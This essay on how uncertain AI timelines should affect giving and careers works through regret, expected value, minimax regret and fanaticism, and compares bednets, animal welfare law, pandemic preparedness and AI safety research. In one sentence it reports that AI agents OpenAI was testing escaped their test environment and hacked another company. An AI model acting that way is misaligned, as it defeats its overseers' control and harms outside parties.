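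Farmed animal work is almost the reverse. The job market is tiny. For three years the job board at Animal Advocacy Careers consistently listed only 600 to 700 non-profit jobs worldwide, about five to seven for each organisation. But staff at Animal Advocacy Careers say people who can run corporate campaigns are among the hardest to hire in the field, because almost nobody has the training. If an experienced campaigner leaves for AI safety, her group may go a long time without a good replacement. If the group survived, she would probably be welcome back.

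General skills transfer best to other causes. In autumn 2026 Animal Advocacy Careers advertised an operations job that covered payments, compliance, recruitment and record-keeping, and told applicants it would look at evidence rather than job titles. Someone who had done that work at an AI safety institute would be well placed to get the job. The organisation's staff also found that most of the people they had placed in the most impactful jobs had already built up experience before joining the movement. So a few years in AI safety needn't be wasted for someone who learned to manage people or run a budget there. Detailed knowledge of the 2026 models would be much less useful to a hen welfare group.

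Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Ord on the forum, expected work aimed at short timelines to transfer "pretty well" to longer ones, and better than work aimed at long timelines would transfer to short ones. He may well be right about people who keep working on AI, the group he meant. His argument applies less to someone who wants to go back to parasitology. It also depends on people having learned something solid, which is what worried Patrick Hoang, the student who refused to rush his degree.

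### Crying wolf

By 2023, after leading AI scientists and company heads had publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction, some people working on the problem worried that they had won attention too early. They thought AI was probably more than ten years from being that dangerous. They expected that by 2028 the public would have seen useful products and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, politicians who had spoken up would feel foolish, and people would stop listening while the danger grew.

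Others replied that AI would keep doing startling things even if dangerous AI took thirty years to arrive, so the early warnings would look better with time. But people who enjoy a technology and haven't been hurt by it may decide that the alarmists nearly deprived them of something wonderful.

Ord expects a loss of credibility in 2027, because many people took the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction rather than an illustration. He says that when someone names a year, most people think they can start complaining once that year comes and the event hasn't happened. He thinks some of them will dismiss the whole community.

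Readers of his essay argued about whether the scenario should have used a later year. One thought that a date from 2028 to 2030 would have kept it relevant for longer, and that even 2030 sounded like science fiction to the general public. One of the scenario's authors answered that the draft was nearly finished when Kokotajlo's median moved, and that changing the date then would have taken a lot of work. Another commenter defended the early date, arguing that it can be prudent to warn people of a serious danger that may come much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't.

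That defence worked for an illustration, but it is less useful now because the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast is that an AI able to replace a company's researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a slowdown. If there is no slowdown and 2027 ends without such an AI, critics can fairly count the failed forecast against the forecasters, though not against everyone who works on AI safety.

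Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about large language models, thinks the damage has already begun. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), he argues that people who proclaimed AGI was near sped up the development they wanted to slow down, because they gave the AI companies free publicity and helped to convince governments that they had to have the technology. He also fears a "boy-who-cried wolf" situation when real AGI arrives. He still thinks that even ten or twenty years isn't long to prepare for AGI.

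Marcus's argument that publicity attracted investment is plausible, though it is hard to know how much of the investment would have come anyway. He is less convincing about the track record. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the doomers' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception", which doesn't fit the forecasts that turned out too cautious. Some of Marcus's own evidence, from a draft he wrote in summer 2025, is now out of date. At the time, he couldn't find any area where language models truly acted without human intervention, but in July 2026, as Singer recounts, OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company.

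#### When a false alarm is worth raising

A warning can be right to give even if nothing happens. If p is the chance of harm, L is the loss the warning would prevent and C is the cost of responding, the warning is worthwhile when

p × L > C.

Suppose a shepherd has one neighbour, and each noise he hears at night has a 1 in 100 chance of being a wolf. If nobody drove the wolf off, he would lose 1,000 units and she would lose 50, but together they can always drive it off. Each of them loses 1 unit of sleep by getting up. An alarm therefore prevents an average loss of 1,050 ÷ 100 = 10.5 units and uses up 2, so he should raise it every time, even though 99 in 100 alarms will be false. There is an 82 percent chance that his first 20 alarms will all be false.

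For the neighbour, answering an alarm prevents an average loss of 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5 units but causes a loss of 1, so she is better off staying in bed, even if she trusts his hearing completely. If she stays in bed and he can't drive off a wolf alone, his alarms are worth nothing to him either, because their calculated value depended on her coming.

An AI that killed everyone would kill the neighbour too, so people's stakes differ less than they do in the story. But people do differ in what they lose by acting on the risk. A researcher who warns about AI may gain attention and funding, while a minister who backs a strict law can lose votes and a company that pauses can lose customers. They also disagree about p. Somebody who thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000 will think the same warning a waste of time. And if Marcus is right that warnings made companies and governments want AI more, L is negative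 for those warnings, and no probability could justify them.

Publishing probabilities would limit some of the damage to credibility. Twenty years without a predicted disaster barely count against a forecaster who put the chance at 1 percent a year, but would discredit one who put it at 50 percent. But a probability can also become an excuse, since someone who always says 1 percent can go years without being shown wrong. Readers need to score many of a forecaster's predictions together. They also need to check whether a response to the warning prevented the harm, because a disaster that was averted can leave the same lack of damage as one that was never going to happen.

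Most people don't judge forecasts that way. One reader told Ord that a full distribution would take an hour to explain to most of their friends, and that "between 2030 and 2040" sounded pathetically vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That statement would remain credible if 2027 and 2030 passed without transformative AI, but it is also less likely to make people change jobs quickly.

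Effective altruism can regain lost credibility, but slowly, as it did after FTX. A missed forecast is much less disgraceful than a fraud. Recovery would take longer if the same people kept replacing one missed date with another.

### The backlash of autumn 2026

Effective altruism's worst publicity since FTX came from a backlash to warnings about AI and had nothing to do with a missed forecast. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post on X warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. DataRepublican, in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, reported that the post had 170 million views. Days later Amodei called for slower development. Right-wing commentators on X suspected an organised campaign, began tracing who funded groups such as METR, and kept finding effective altruists.

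The Trump administration soon joined in. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reported that Trump had called the risk from AI a hoax and that official Defense Department accounts had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Singer at first took the slogan for satire. According to Axios, a memo circulating in the White House attacked the movement as catastrophist, globalist and sectarian. AFP quoted a White House memo, perhaps the same one, accusing effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families". Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, compared the movement to Marxism.

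AI was advancing fast, and these critics feared that effective altruists would slow it down and let China win. They weren't complaining that AI had failed to arrive. The Economist, in a leader published in the Hindustan Times, told readers to take the attacks as a sign of the movement's influence. Later that September OpenAI dropped plans to release its latest model because it had seemed too dangerous in testing, which gave the warnings some support. Evidently a movement can lose goodwill not only by being early and wrong but also by obstructing something others want when it is roughly right.

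Nobody has yet shown that effective altruism has lost money or members because of the attacks. Robinson, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that people had become curious about the movement, and pointed to attendance at its New York conference in October. But the attacks aren't only about AI. The line about shrimp is aimed at people who work on animal welfare. They are now unpopular in Washington too, even though most of them have never warned about superintelligence.

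The attacks could also do more harm if AI comes late. DataRepublican's first example of what is wrong with effective altruism was spending a billion dollars on a future AI catastrophe instead of stopping malaria in children. Many effective altruists have questioned that choice too, and it would be much harder to defend in 2035 if transformative AI had not arrived.

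## Comparing regret in both directions

If a donor moves her money from bednets to AI safety and transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2030, she will have failed people she could have helped. If she keeps buying bednets and transformative AI arrives in 2029, she may also have lost something, if work on AI safety would have made the arrival go better. Critics of the shift mostly talk about the first loss and its defenders about the second. Comparing the two requires measuring both in the same units and estimating how likely each is.

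### Two outcomes and three choices

Suppose that a dollar given to global health does 1 unit of good whenever transformative AI arrives. A dollar given to AI safety does 5 units if transformative AI arrives early and 0.2 units if it arrives late. These values are invented to illustrate the comparison. A donor can move all, half or none of her money from global health to AI safety.

| Choice | Value if AI comes early | Value if timelines run long | Regret if AI comes early | Regret if timelines run long |
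|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift everything | 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shift half | 3 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Shift nothing | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

If she has $200 million that would otherwise avert 40,000 deaths from malaria, her worst regret from leaving (0.8) is equivalent to 32,000 deaths and her worst regret from staying (4) to 160,000. The regret from staying is five times as large, but that alone doesn't show she should leave, because the regret from leaving may be much more likely.

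Let p be the chance that AI comes early. A dollar of AI work then does 5p + 0.2(1 − p) units of good on average, or 0.2 + 4.8p. That is more than 1 when

p > 0.8 / 4.8, or about 17 percent.

Above 17 percent, every dollar she shifts does more good on average than a dollar she leaves in global health, so she should shift all of it. Below 17 percent she should shift none. Shifting half is never the best choice on average, at least while the last dollar does as much good as the first. (With large sums it doesn't, which is a separate reason to split.)

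If AI work is worth 2 instead of 5 when AI comes early, the threshold rises to 0.8 / 1.8, or 44 percent. The next table applies both values to the low, middle and high estimates of the chance of early arrival (15, 40 and 70 percent). A dollar spent on global health is worth 1 throughout.

| Chance that AI comes early | Average value of AI work, if worth 5 early | Average value, if worth 2 early | Early value at which AI work breaks even |
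|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.92 | 0.47 | 5.5 |
| 40% | 2.12 | 0.92 | 2.2 |
| 70% | 3.56 | 1.46 | 1.3 |

Whether to shift depends on the assumed value of AI work as much as on the timeline. Two people who both value AI work at 5 don't need to settle whether the chance of short timelines is 40 or 70 percent, since they should shift either way. But two people who agree on 40 percent can reach opposite conclusions if one values AI work at 5 and the other at 2.

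Giving global health a steady value of 1 is also a simplification. It suits bednets, which protect children within months, better than research that pays off decades later. In a comment on Miles Brundage's 2022 forum post *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, a reader called Carl observed that a technology which needs 30 years to have its effect is less than half as important to someone whose median AI timeline is 20 years. Even a bednet does less good if AI kills everyone two years later. If early AI halved the value of global health work, the thresholds would fall from 17 to 15 percent and from 44 to 35 percent.

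### Where a value of 5 could come from

For AI safety work to be worth 5, the donor's $200 million would have to do as much good as averting 200,000 deaths, or 1 in 40,000 of the roughly 8 billion people alive. Counting all deaths equally and leaving out future generations, her money would do that much good if it lowered the chance that early AI kills everyone by 1 in 40,000. For AI safety work to be worth 2, her money would have to lower that chance by 1 in 100,000.

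Nobody can tell whether a research grant has lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 40,000 or 1 in 100,000. But if there is a 40 percent chance that advanced AI arrives early, the donor should shift everything in the first case and nothing in the second.

The true value could also be far outside this range. Suppose early AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and $40 billion of safety work would halve that chance. The work would avert 400 million deaths on average, at $100 each. That would make it 50 times as good as global health, so a 2 percent chance of early AI would justify the shift. A sceptic could reply that the research would barely change what AI companies do. If so, AI work might be only a tenth as good as global health even if AI came early, and no forecast could justify the shift.

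Effective altruists have put far more effort into forecasting the timeline. Brundage thought that by 2022 people had spent at least dozens of years of work on it, possibly hundreds or thousands, and that the returns were diminishing. The tables suggest a further reason to agree with him. A donor torn between 2 and 50 would learn more from a good study of what past safety grants achieved than from another forecast.

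### Whether regret is a reason to hedge

A donor may feel that she should split her money because she would hate to be badly wrong either way. If she weighs each regret by its probability, though, that fear doesn't change what she should do. Her average regret is

average value of the best choice in each outcome − average value of her own choice.

Regret is the value of the best choice in hindsight minus the value of the choice made. The average value of the best choice in hindsight is the same whatever a person chooses, so she minimises her average regret by maximising the average value of her own choice. With a 40 percent chance of early AI, and a best choice worth 5 if AI comes early and 1 if it doesn't, that average is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. Shifting everything does 2.12 units of good on average and leaves an average regret of 0.48. Shifting half does 1.56 and leaves 1.04, and shifting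 nothing does 1 and leaves 1.6. Someone who compares average values and then subtracts something for regret is counting the same losses twice.

Regret matters separately only under a different rule. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed one in 1951, in a discussion of Abraham Wald's work. Wald had studied the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. In the first table, that means shifting nothing, because global health does 1 unit of good either way and AI work might do only 0.2. The choice would be the same even if AI work did a million units of good when AI came early. Savage found Wald's rule much too pessimistic and suggested choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, a rule now called minimax regret.

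Suppose the donor shifts a share x of her money. Her regret is 4(1 − x) if AI comes early and 0.8x if timelines run long. Raising x makes one regret smaller and the other larger, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

4(1 − x) = 0.8x, so x = 4 / 4.8, or about 83 percent.

Her regret is then 0.67 whatever happens, compared with up to 4 if she had shifted nothing. If AI work is worth 2 when AI comes early, the equation becomes 1 − x = 0.8x, and she shifts 56 percent.

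Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, derives the same kind of split for a health planner who has two treatments and doesn't know which is better. If treatment A could be better by at most M(A), and treatment B by at most M(B), the planner gives B to a share

M(B) / (M(A) + M(B))

of the patients. A planner who gives everyone the same treatment might be giving everyone the wrong one. By splitting, the planner is sure to treat some patients wrongly but can't make the mistake with all of them. The result doesn't depend on simply adding up benefits, since Manski (2009), in *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture*, found that the rule leads to splits in a large class of other problems.

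Manski uses minimax regret where nobody can defend a particular set of probabilities. Its main weakness here is that it ignores probabilities altogether, so a donor who followed it would shift 83 percent of her money whether the chance of early AI was 1 percent or 99 percent. Evidence about AI timelines is poor, but it can still narrow that range.

She could compromise by trusting the range from 15 to 70 percent but no particular number within it. If AI work is worth 5, it does 0.08 units less than global health on average at the bottom of the range and 2.56 more at the top. By Manski's formula, she should then shift 2.56 / 2.64, or 97 percent. If AI work is worth 2, it does 0.53 less at the bottom and 0.46 more at the top, and she should shift 46 percent. Using the evidence has moved the two answers further apart, so she still has to judge the value of the work even if she hedges against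 uncertainty about the timeline.

Another rule leads to an even split. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a forum summary of a finance paper by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal, applies their result to donations. If a donor is very unsure of every option, and about equally so, dividing her money evenly gives her close to the best possible worst case. She shouldn't do nothing, because that is an uncertain option too. The choice between malaria charities and AI safety doesn't meet the condition, since randomised trials have tested bednets and nobody has tested a plan for controlling superintelligence. The result would suit someone choosing among five AI safety groups that she can't tell apart.

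#### Minding bad results more than good ones

A donor might also split her giving because she is risk-averse about how much good she does. Suppose she cares about proportions, so that going from 1 unit of good to 2 matters as much to her as going from 2 to 4. Under Manski's formula for this case, her minimax-regret share falls from 83 to 50 percent if AI work is worth 5, and from 56 to 38 percent if it is worth 2. If she uses probabilities instead, and puts the chance of early AI at 40 percent, she should shift 35 percent when AI work is worth 5, compared with everything if she were not risk-averse.

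This kind of caution makes sense with one's own savings, because a second million dollars improves a person's life less than the first. It is harder to justify in charity, where saving the ten-thousandth child matters as much as saving the first. Effective altruism also accounts for only a small share of the world's spending. Governments and other donors put tens of billions of dollars a year into global health, so the world's money would still be divided between the causes even if the whole movement chose AI. This argument is weaker for the children GiveWell's next grant would reach, since other donors may not step in to help them.

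### How a rejected option can reverse the choice

Minimax regret can also violate Chernoff's condition, which many decision theorists accept. The condition says, roughly, that removing an option you didn't want shouldn't change your choice among the rest. *Decision Theory*, a University of Washington problem set, gives the example of two friends who choose chocolate cake from a menu that also has lemon cake and ice cream. When the waiter says the ice cream is unavailable, one friend insists on lemon cake instead, which the other reasonably thinks is irrational.

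Suppose someone who follows minimax regret is choosing a career and can't split her time between jobs. With the values in the first table, her worst regret is 0.8 if she chooses AI safety and 4 if she chooses global health, so she chooses AI safety. Then a laboratory offers her a job on a slow research project that would do 5 units of good if timelines are long and none if AI comes early.

| Job | Value if AI comes early | Value if timelines run long | Worst regret |
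|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 5 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Global health | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Slow research project | 0 | 5 | 5 |

She turns down the laboratory because it has the largest worst regret. But its offer has raised her worst regret in AI safety from 0.8 to 4.8, because the laboratory would have been better by that much if timelines run long. So she switches to global health, even though nothing about AI safety or global health has changed and a job she doesn't take leaves the people she might help no better or worse off.

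Regret is about missed chances, so learning of another project she could have funded might reasonably change how the donor feels in 2035. But it would be odd for a family in Chad to lose their bednets, or get them back, because a donor had heard about a project she didn't fund. The 83 percent split could also change if the calculation included farmed animals, pandemics and everything else she could have paid for. Comparing average values avoids this problem, because adding an unchosen option doesn't change the order of the others.

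The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed regret theory in 1982, mainly to explain how people choose, including why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. In their theory, people use probabilities but give large regrets more than proportionate weight. They may even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which Loomes and Sugden didn't think was necessarily irrational.

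In a simple version, each regret counts as its square. The donor compares 4² = 16 if AI comes early with 0.8² = 0.64 if timelines run long, and shifts if p is above 0.64 / 16.64, or about 4 percent. Squaring lowers the threshold from 17 percent to 4 because the larger regret would come from failing to shift, although people usually mention regret as a reason to be careful about shifting. If AI work is worth 2, the threshold only falls from 44 percent to 39.

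Real donors may feel regret the other way round. People tend to regret something they did more than something they failed to do, and leaving a malaria charity is an action whose victims are easy to picture. Donors may act to avoid that regret, but this isn't a good reason for their choice, since giving is meant to help other people rather than to spare the donor's feelings.

### Whether a 10 percent chance is enough

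Mjreard claims, in reply to Bouchard, that a 10 percent chance of early AI is enough. This doesn't hold with the values in the first table. At 10 percent, a dollar of AI work does 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.68 units of good on average, which is less than a dollar spent on global health does. To match global health, a dollar of AI work would have to do at least 8.2 units of good if AI came early. Mjreard may well think it does more than that, but the argument then depends on a claim about value that the 10 percent figure doesn't support.

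Arepo objected that the money might otherwise help prevent a nuclear war. Mjreard answered that a comparison of expected values already includes this, since money spent on disarmament would be a missed chance in the 10 percent of cases where transformative AI was coming. Mjreard is right about the method, but it still requires estimates. Arepo listed three that matter: how likely AI is to arrive after this decade, how likely other catastrophes are each year, and how bad they would be in the long run.

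Arepo argued that if companies make their models much larger and still don't get transformative AI, that is a reason to doubt that the same approach will produce it in the following decade. Work from 2026 would then be mostly out of date when AI arrived, whereas much of it would still be useful if AI arrived in the early 2030s. With a 10 percent chance of early arrival, and AI work worth 5 units of good in that case, shifting is worthwhile if the work does at least 0.56 units of good on average when timelines are long, rather than 0.2.

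Arepo suggested that pessimistic estimates might be correct in giving other catastrophes a 1 to 2 percent chance of collapsing civilisation each year, and that a collapse might be nearly half as bad as extinction. Over ten years, that is a 10 to 18 percent chance of collapse, which is about as bad as a 5 to 9 percent chance of extinction. If transformative AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving this decade, and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone if it does, the chance of extinction from AI is 1 percent. On these numbers, the other dangers are several times larger.

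The value of spending on a danger depends on how much each dollar reduces it, so the larger danger isn't always the better use of money. Mjreard's best point is that effective altruism has, by Mjreard's count, only a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year, so it makes sense to use them on something important "that no one else is doing effective work on". This argument was more convincing before 2026, when heads of AI companies hadn't yet briefed the UN Security Council on the danger from AI. If other people are now taking up the problem, the next dollar probably does less than the first ones did.

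A probability is more useful for deciding how much to spend on a cause than for deciding whether the cause is justified. Carl argued to Brundage that if the chance of AGI in the next ten years doubles, so does the amount worth spending on a result that matters only if AGI comes by then. A funder who would pay $50 million for such a result at 10 percent should pay up to $100 million at 20 percent and $200 million at 40. Brundage doubted that many large decisions were so sensitive to timelines. Carl replied that funding a preferred AI company or spending on American politics could use up billions of dollars a year. A funder making decisions that large has good reason to care whether the chance is 10 percent or 20.

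### If AI safety work does harm

The tables assume that AI safety work always does at least a little good. But it could also do harm, and henryaj and Marcus argue that it already has, by speeding up AI development.

Suppose that if AI comes early, AI safety work does either 5 units of good or 5 units of harm.

| Chance that the work does harm | Average value if AI comes early | Chance of early AI needed to justify shifting |
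|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 17% |
| 10% | 4 | 21% |
| 30% | 2 | 44% |
| 40% | 1 | no chance is high enough |

A 30 percent chance that AI work does harm reduces its value from 5 to 2. At 40 percent, it is worth only as much as global health work, even if AI is certain to come early. So a donor can accept the shortest timelines and the importance of the problem and still be right to keep giving where she does now, if she doubts she can tell helpful work from harmful work.

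Under minimax regret, a possible harm counts in full however unlikely it is. If AI work could do 5 units of harm, the donor's worst regret from shifting everything to it is 6, because she also gives up the 1 unit of good that global health would have done. Manski's formula then gives a share of 4/10, so she should shift 40 percent instead of 83.

In the thread under Bouchard's post, Arepo was most worried about strategies that could start a conflict. Arepo read Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as calling for an arms race with China. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had written about sabotaging the AI projects of countries that went too far, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had written about bombing data centres that broke an international ban. Mjreard replied that Hendrycks and Yudkowsky were describing what their view of the world implied, not campaigning for attacks,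 and that very little of effective altruism's money went to any of these people. Arepo called the first claim "grossly disingenuous", arguing that Yudkowsky had presented air strikes as something we need to be ready for.

Arepo is probably right about what the authors wanted, but Mjreard's point about money matters more to a donor. If her grant pays for a team that tests models for dangerous abilities, Yudkowsky's views on air strikes are weak evidence of whether that team will do harm.

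David T, another commenter, raised a more ordinary danger that does apply to mainstream work. Careful lobbying could persuade a legislature to pause AI systems that would have helped medical researchers and never become dangerous. People would then lose the treatments and gain no safety. David T thought this was a risk if short timelines are wrong and probably a greater one if they are right. The second claim is doubtful because, although more capable AI would give people more to lose from a pause, it would also make a pause more likely to be necessary.

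David T also pointed out that effective altruists have funded opposing efforts. Donors have supported both a charity that turned into a company racing to build AI and lobbyists who want to stop all such companies. David T wrote that both gifts could have been mistakes, but that it is hard to believe both were good. A donor who says she supports "AI safety" in general therefore hasn't said which side she is on. She may lower her chance of doing harm by choosing projects that both sides would welcome, such as independent testing, though a company can use even those test results to improve its model.

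### When the stakes swamp everything else

Many effective altruists also count the people who would live in future if humanity survives, and there could be trillions of them. If that makes AI work worth a million units instead of 5, the threshold falls from 17 percent to about 1 in 1.2 million. Nearly any forecast would then justify shifting everything to AI work, and it would hardly matter if short timelines proved wrong.

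But the same reasoning can justify almost anything. In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until the tiny chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet the better bet. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome can be better than a certain benefit of any ordinary size.

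A 15 or 40 percent chance of early AI is far higher than the chance that the mugger in Pascal's mugging keeps his promise. But the chance that one donor's money changes what happens is tiny, such as the 1 in 40,000 chance for $200 million.

Some philosophers, including Hayden Wilkinson, think we should accept fanaticism because rejecting it is worse. If you were certain to save one life, you would presumably give that up for a 99 percent chance of saving ten, and that for a 98 percent chance of saving a hundred. After a thousand such offers, each multiplying the lives by ten and the chance by 0.99, you would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of saving an unimaginable number of people, and you would have thought every step was an improvement. This suggests that the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. To reject that conclusion, you have to either refuse some offer, and so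 say that a 1 percent smaller chance matters more than ten times as many lives, or accept each trade while denying that the trades add up to an improvement.

A second answer is to ignore very small chances. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring any chance below 1 in 10,000, which he took to be a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the day, because such men don't worry about that risk. The donor's chance of doing good by giving her $200 million to AI safety is 1 in 40,000, so by that standard she should ignore it. But a hundred donors like her would together have a chance of about 1 in 400, well above the limit. It makes little sense for each of them to treat her gift as worthless if the gifts are clearly worth making together.

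One can also cap how much any outcome counts. Then the mugger can't keep raising the value of his offer, and a future with a trillion people may count for only a little more than one with a hundred billion. But near the cap, saving billions more people counts for almost nothing, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks each life matters equally.

The last answer is to doubt the estimate of a million. Karnofsky argued in 2011, when he was at GiveWell, that a very high estimate based on weak evidence should change our prior expectations only a little. A donor who reads a rough calculation that one charity is a million times better than bednets has mostly learned that the calculation is unreliable. The effects of a grant made today may also fade long before they reach people a thousand years from now. Preventing a nuclear war might help those people too, so counting them raises the value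 of both that cause and AI safety, and may not change the comparison between the two by much.

This last answer is the most useful in practice, because it doesn't require anyone to settle what a rational person should do with tiny probabilities. It still gives the future weight, since someone who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the calculation is right has a value of 10,000 to deal with. She can find out how much depends on that value by doing the comparison twice, once with future generations and once without them. If AI work still comes out ahead when she counts only people alive today, she doesn't need future generations to justify it. Otherwise, her case for leaving global health depends on them, and she should say so to anyone she asks to follow her.

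## Choosing work that keeps its value whenever AI arrives

Work that keeps its value whenever AI arrives can still be a poor choice, although some people hope that choosing it will limit their regret. In the comparison with AI safety, global health did the same good whenever AI arrived, but a donor who stayed with it had a regret of 4 if AI came early.

Testing a project therefore takes four estimates:

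1. the good it does if AI comes early
2. the good it does if AI comes late
3. the good the best alternative does if AI comes early
4. the good the best alternative does if AI comes late

Comparing the first two shows whether the project is robust, and comparing them with the last two gives its regret in each case. The probability of each case is considered afterwards. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) likewise separates a timeline's probability from its leverage, meaning how much good an effort does if that timeline turns out to be right.

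### Three arguments that AI makes other causes useless

The test would be easy if AI made all other work worthless. In July 2025, Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author at Rethink Priorities examined the view that it does. They had often heard this view at a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area from people who had begun to doubt their own projects.

Some people expect aligned AI (roughly, AI that does what we want) to eradicate malaria and end factory farming, which would make today's charities unnecessary. Clatterbuck and her co-author answer that five years of saved lives would still count even if AI then eradicated the disease. The argument would also make work on AI safety unnecessary, since AI that can solve everything could presumably solve that too. And solutions have to be adopted as well as invented. If AI designed cheap meat grown from cells, someone would have to build the factories,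 customers would have to want it, and meat companies would use AI to defend their own products. AI that reflects what most people want might even make factory farms bigger and more efficient.

A commenter thought the factories might take only a couple of years, because AI could design a better process and rich investors could pay for many plants at once. Clatterbuck conceded that this was a weak part of the case, but still expected social and legal barriers. *The future will be weirder than that*, a 2026 forum post, denies that transformative AI and factory farming could coexist for long. It criticises animal advocates who expect AI to outthink everyone while the farm lobby carries on as it did in 2026. That criticism is fair, but if politics after AI is unpredictable, advocates can't safely rely on it to help hens.

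A 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI takes only about 10 percent off the value of other work, because that work will still have mattered in the other 90 percent of cases. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons, which is a good reason to spend more on AI than on nuclear weapons. Some people think misaligned AI will probably kill everyone, in which case nothing else we do matters. But a worldwide nuclear war would also make most other work pointless, as the Rethink Priorities analysis observes, and hardly anyone wants to stop all work except preventing one.

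A third group would rather save money, keep their options open and wait until the world is more stable. Clatterbuck and her co-author reply that people can always make a case for waiting for more information, and that a cause loses its experts if everyone pauses. Some knowledge should also last, such as what makes a chicken suffer. They also argue, less convincingly, that if AI might help or hinder a project and we have no idea which, the possibilities cancel out and the original plan is still the best bet. But for many projects, the most likely outcome is that AI will make the plan irrelevant. For example, a company's promise about cages does no good if the company no longer exists, and no equally likely benefit makes up for that.

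In all three arguments, the arrival of AI is a single event that determines everything afterwards. Clatterbuck and her co-author think it may be a long, uneven process. They recall that in 1951 Bertrand Russell expected nuclear weapons to lead to human extinction, a return to barbarism or a world government by the end of the century. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy continued to matter. But one failed prediction isn't much evidence, and AI, unlike nuclear weapons, could do scientific research.

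### Why some problems are harder for AI to solve

Clatterbuck and her co-author suggest asking which of four dimensions a project has to succeed on: innovation, culture, politics and economics. A project that needs several has more ways to fail. Suppose AI has a 90 percent chance of solving a project's innovation problems, an 80 percent chance of solving its economic ones, and a 40 percent chance each for the cultural and political ones. If a new malaria drug needs only innovation and economics, its chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. Ending factory farming needs all four, so its chance is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 12 percent.

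These numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the dimensions are independent, which they may not be. For example, Clatterbuck wondered about a future in which cheap alternatives to meat arrive before people want them, and the price then changes the culture quickly. Few projects need only innovation. Excellent HIV treatments already existed when the American aid cuts removed much of the money and staff needed to deliver them.

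It also matters whether a project has opponents who will use AI. Meat companies will use it against animal advocates, so human effort may decide which side wins, while malaria work has no such opponents. This framework can show that AI is unlikely to make a project redundant, but not that people working on the project now will succeed, since a political fight that is hard for AI is probably hard for them too.

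### Testing four projects

Suppose someone is choosing between four projects at the end of 2026, and AI will arrive at the start of either 2030 or 2060. One unit is the good that a dollar spent on bednets does if AI arrives in 2060. The other values are illustrative, and the value for hens depends on how much a hen's suffering matters.

Malaria nets handed out in 2027 will have provided nearly all their protection by 2030. Someone who worked for the Against Malaria Foundation, replying to freedomandutility's *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?* (2022), said that AI timelines made no difference to their daily work on net distributions. Early AI could still remove the higher adult earnings that make up about a third of the nets' value in GiveWell's model. If it also had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, including the children the nets saved, the nets would keep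 about 60 percent of their expected value (0.67 × 0.9).

A farmed animal welfare law does its good over many years. Suppose a law would keep hens out of cages for twenty years from the start of 2029 and do 1.6 units of good in all. If AI arrives in 2030 and makes the law irrelevant, the law will have been in force for one year and done 0.08 units. After a two-day review, Lizka and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, advised advocates to count any effects after such a change as roughly zero unless they had a specific reason to think the effects would last. They thought parts of American law might survive, though. The Department of Agriculture has to buy surplus farm products, for example. A similar rule could keep animal farms going after people had stopped eating meat, so advocates have a strong reason to prevent laws like that.

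**Pandemic preparedness** could become more valuable if AI comes early. Clatterbuck gives the example of making it harder to buy ingredients for biological weapons. This is now a decent but not great bet, because most people who might want such a weapon don't know how to make one. It will matter much more if AI teaches them. Natural pandemics will remain a danger if AI comes late. Suppose the work does 1.5 units of good if AI comes early and 0.9 if it comes late. The early value applies only to measures that can be ready in time, so a disease-monitoring network that takes ten years to build would do much less good if AI comes early.

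AI safety research tied to today's models produces 5 units of value if AI comes early (2 on a less hopeful view) and 0.2 if it comes late. Even the early value depends on transformative AI working much like current models. Lizka and West make a similar point about teaching AI to care about animals. A change to one model's written principles may disappear when developers adopt a new training method, while a regulation or a long-term company commitment is more likely to last.

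| Project | Value if AI comes in 2030 | Value if AI comes in 2060 | Largest regret if AI research is worth 5 early | Largest regret if it is worth 2 early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 0.6 | 1 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Animal welfare law | 0.08 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Research on today's models | 5 or 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

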